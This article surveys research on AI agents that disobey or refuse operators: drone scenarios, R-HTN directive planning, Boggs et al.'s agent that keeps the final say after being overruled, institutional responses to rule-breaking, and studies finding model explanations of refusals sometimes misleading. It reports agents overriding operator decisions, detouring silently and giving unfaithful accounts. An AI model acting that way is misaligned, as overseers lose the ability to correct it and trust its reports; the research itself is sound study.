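Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should be open about declining a task and should not hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. The constitution also counts false impressions as deception when Claude creates them through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec by default prohibit the company's models from misleading users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Under either set of rules, Cara's selective account would be as unacceptable as the phone call.

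But neither company requires its models to offer a counternarrative. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining. A model can therefore follow the rule on open refusal without telling the other person what was wrong with the request. Such a refusal is honest, but it explains far less than the objection Cara's supervisor needed.

It is also unclear whose rules, if any, applied to MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh writes that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to produce such an attack when asked through their websites. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

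## Explaining a refusal to the person in charge

An agent that can refuse is harder to predict than one that always obeys. Dannenhauer and colleagues conclude that any agent able to rebel should also be able to explain its behaviour, and not only when it rebels. An operator who knows his agent can refuse may suspect a refusal whenever it does something odd, though he would attribute the same behaviour in an obedient agent to an obstacle or a fault. So the agent sometimes has to explain that it wasn't rebelling.

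### The delivery drone

Dannenhauer and colleagues consider a drone whose operator has told it to deliver a package and return. The map shows a stretch of water, and the operator is too far away to see any of the area. In the simplest version, the drone flies straight there and back, and the operator has no questions because he sees the route he expected.

Suppose instead that the drone treats flying over water as dangerous and the operator doesn't know this. He sees it take a slightly longer route and asks whether it was pursuing another goal. It says no. He then asks whether the plan was the most efficient one, and it says yes, this was the most direct route "given my preferences". He learns that it considers flying over water too dangerous only when he asks why it didn't do so. The answer about efficiency is true, but an operator who missed its last three words would think no shorter route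 was available. The drone could have told him about its preference before take-off, or he could have checked its plan. Since neither happened, it was rebelling without realising it.

In the next version, the operator knows about the water but not about a large fire. He sees the drone reach the water's edge, stop heading for the drop-off point and go round the other way. After the delivery, it flies home across the water it normally avoids. He could reasonably suspect that it had picked up a second package. When he asks about the turn, the drone answers that a fire blocked its path. It says it crossed the water because it was low on fuel and getting home mattered more than avoiding the water. He then asks why it didn't take the short cut over the water as soon as it saw the fire. The drone replies that it was still planning to avoid the water at that point, and had to replan later because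 it used more fuel than expected. To give this answer, it has to remember what it believed at the time, because the short cut looks better in hindsight.

The drone abandons its orders only in the last version. It comes across a serious car crash, drops the delivery and airlifts the driver to hospital, though Dannenhauer and colleagues admit that such an airlift may be beyond current drones. The operator sees it fly to the hospital and return with the delivery unfinished. When he asks why, it says it formed a new goal of helping a crash victim, because its programming requires it to prevent loss of life and the injuries looked serious. It couldn't finish the delivery afterwards because carrying the driver had used up its fuel. The operator may still think the drone misjudged the injuries, but he now knows that its decision rested on that judgement and can dispute it.

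### Tracing a decision back

To answer such questions, the drone needs a trace, a stored record of how it made its decisions. If the operator asks why it adopted a new goal, the drone can work back to the obstacle it inferred, then to the step of its plan that failed, and then to its reason for choosing that plan.

An operator rarely wants all of this at once, so Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest answers at several levels of detail. The agent might first say that it gave up its goal because it found a discrepancy it couldn't resolve. If the operator asks why it couldn't, the agent says which action it couldn't perform and which part of the goal depended on that action. In research that Mirsky cites, operators trusted an agent more and performed better when they could request information as needed than when they received a fixed sequence of explanations.

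After a refusal, the operator will also want to know whether there was another way to do the job. The agent can search for alternative plans, or work out what would happen under a plan the operator proposes. Proving that no acceptable plan exists is generally not feasible, so the agent can honestly say that it found no safe way to do the task, but usually not that there is none.

Traces also take up space. An agent may carry out thousands of actions between conversations with its operator and change its goals several times, and at each change it has to decide how many rejected plans to store as evidence. It could save space by working out an explanation only when somebody asks. Dannenhauer and colleagues leave the choice open, but they don't mention a drawback of waiting. A drone that reconstructs its reasons from what it knows now may give a good reason that played no part in its decision,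 which would make its account a counternarrative rather than an explanation.

Dannenhauer and colleagues proposed these mechanisms without building them. In the same year, Boggs and colleagues built an agent with a simple version of them. When the agent objects to a goal, it stores its reason, such as the native plants that pursuing the goal would kill, then sends the operator that reason and any alternative goals it would accept.

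### Drones that refuse without explaining

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues developed how an agent refuses much further than how it explains the refusal. Their planner, R-HTN, uses hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller tasks until they reach single actions. They add directives, such as "avoid any red zone", where a red zone is a hazardous area. Formally, a directive is a function that takes a state of the world and returns "true" if something in it needs the agent's attention, such as a drone inside a red zone.

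Before each action, the planner checks the current state against every directive. If it finds no violation, it then checks the state that the action should produce. If either state violates a directive, the planner revises the task list before the drone moves. In the drone test, it picks the move that brings the drone closest to the destination while keeping it out of red zones. It then replans, so the drone can return to a shorter path if the zone disappears.

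Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested compliant drones, which ignore the directives and obey commands; adaptive drones, which replan; and nonadaptive drones, which stop when they would break a directive and wait for a new command. Each episode put five drones on a 20-by-20 grid with ten red zones. The zones either stayed in place or moved at random, with a probability of up to 50% at each time step. The researchers averaged the results over 100 episodes for each setting.

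| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half the compliant total |

Refusal alone kept the nonadaptive drones safe, but they got slightly less done than the drones that obeyed. The adaptive drones did best because they found another route. The scoring also contributed to their lead, and a milder penalty for red zones would have made obedience look better. Each drone started with 38 points and lost one for an ordinary step, but 20 for any step into, within or out of a red zone. A compliant drone that entered a zone could therefore make at most one more move before its points ran out, unless the zone moved away.

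None of these drones explains why it turned aside, so a real operator would be as puzzled as the one whose delivery drone went round the water. The planner has much of the information an explanation needs, since it records the task each move serves and can identify the directive that ruled out the obvious move. But when a situation triggers two directives at once, the planner picks one arbitrarily, so a truthful explanation could give no reason for that choice. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave explanation to future work.

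### Who has the last word

For that work, Coman and Aha adopt three requirements, which they credit to a 2025 article by Mirsky and two co-authors. A disobedient agent should be transparent, explaining why it is disobeying; justifiable, with a clear rationale based on defensible principles; and controllable, so that the user can override its disobedience.

The attribution is doubtful because Mirsky is the sole author of the article's extended version, which contains no such list. That version does call for transparent reasoning and explainable overrides, but it differs on who should have ultimate control. Mirsky wants human designers, not users, to keep it, for example over the thresholds at which a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency.

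It matters who can override a robot guide dog. A user who can override it could order it to lead him in front of a car he can't see, which is what the robot is there to prevent. If only its designers can override it, he is safe from that mistake but can't overrule the robot when it is wrong.

Much of the fear of disobedient machines is a fear of machines that nobody can stop. Mirsky's example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that overrides its crew's instructions and endangers their lives. A human override addresses this fear only if the agent can't refuse the override too. In the design by Boggs and colleagues, the agent can refuse it, because the agent makes the final decision after the operator has rejected its objection. People also can't override a refusal they don't notice, such as a silent detour, so control depends on transparency. Mirsky also worries that somebody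 could exploit an agent's capacity to disobey to make it override its own safeguards.

Overruling an agent does harm when the agent is right. In the simulation by Boggs and colleagues, drones objected to spraying herbicide on invasive plants when endangered ones grew nearby. Compared with an operator who never overruled the drones, one who always did lowered the share of endangered plants that survived by about 60 percentage points and raised the share of invasive plants removed by about the same amount. Whether the drones gave in after being overruled changed both shares by only about 20 points.

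These numbers don't show that the operator should have given in. The drones were right about the endangered plants, but an operator may care more about removing the invasive ones. When the researchers gave both aims equal weight, the overall score was the same whether or not the drones gave in.

The simulated operator overruled the agent at random, but a person who has heard why an agent refuses can sometimes resolve its objection. Boggs and colleagues recount an example from Briggs and Scheutz in which a robot refuses to walk off a ledge. The person promises to catch it and repeats the order, and the robot complies. This is better than an override because the robot still takes its safety into account, although it has to trust the person's promise. A designer could encourage such exchanges by showing the operator the agent's reason before he can overrule it, at least when there is time to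 read it.

### When disobedience points to a bad rule

An override settles one dispute but doesn't change the rule behind it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an institution could sort deliberate rule-breaking by the reasons for it and respond to each kind differently.

In three of their examples, a driverless car breaks the speed limit. One taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner, when nobody is likely to notice. The institution punishes this as direct disobedience and may improve its monitoring. Another taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency, and the institution accepts the justification and waives the fine. The last car always speeds, because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford the fines. The institution treats this as trolling, punishes it and gives the car no say in reforming the rule.

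In one example of civil disobedience, activists openly post images for breast self-examination on a platform that prohibits explicit content, and they accept being banned for it. The institution still punishes them, but it also records their protest as a signal that the rule may need reform.

All three cars do the same thing, so the institution has to rely heavily on each agent's account. It checks that the account is relevant, fits the case record and doesn't contradict reliable evidence. If no account passes, it normally treats the act as direct disobedience, so an agent that can't explain itself gets the same treatment as one that hoped to disobey unnoticed.

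Under this scheme, the drone that stopped for the car crash made a justified exception, and the rule about finishing deliveries does not change. That seems too cautious. If drones keep abandoning deliveries for the same good reason, somebody should rewrite the rule, but only declared protests enter the reform record. Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the scheme, and they acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution. They leave appeals to future work.

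### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A taxi that sped to save time might later discover that its passenger was ill and give that as its reason for speeding. The evidence would support this explanation, but if the taxi's planner kept a trace of its decisions, an investigator could find out that the illness had played no part. Large language models keep no comparable record, and a model's explanation of its refusal is more text from the same model.

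In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 language models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. A model might give no reason, say it was unable to help, cite its developer's policy or object that the request was wrong. Most models gave mainly ethical reasons. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people viewed refusals without an explanation more negatively, so giving a reason can improve how people view a refusal, whether or not it is the real reason.

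To find out how much such reasons reveal, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five observer models then predicted what it would answer about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes how the model really decides, it should improve the predictions. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

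gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations helped observers make predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. But depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

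The average gain on moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% on questions about diabetes. This is discouraging, given how often models cite ethics when they refuse. Still, choosing whom a car should hit is a different task from declining a request, so the figure may not apply to refusals.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the gain came from having a plausible account of the answer, and only a little from information specific to the model.

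*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that existing tests don't suit language models' explanations, partly because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness would limit even a perfect observer to a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B, one of the models they tested. The model's explanations achieved a gain of 36%, so randomness accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

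Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may be closer to the cause of a refusal than the message the user receives. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four such open models. When they held a particular piece of reasoning fixed, the model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less. So the reasoning influences the decision, though it may not be a truthful account of the model's reasons.

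An operator can also test a stated reason by fixing the problem and asking again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models that had rejected an option, saying its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. In one of three sets of tests, supplying the fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The other two sets showed no reliable difference. In about 32% of the specific complaints Rastogi examined, the profile already contained the fact, so it makes sense to check that an objection is accurate before trying to answer it.
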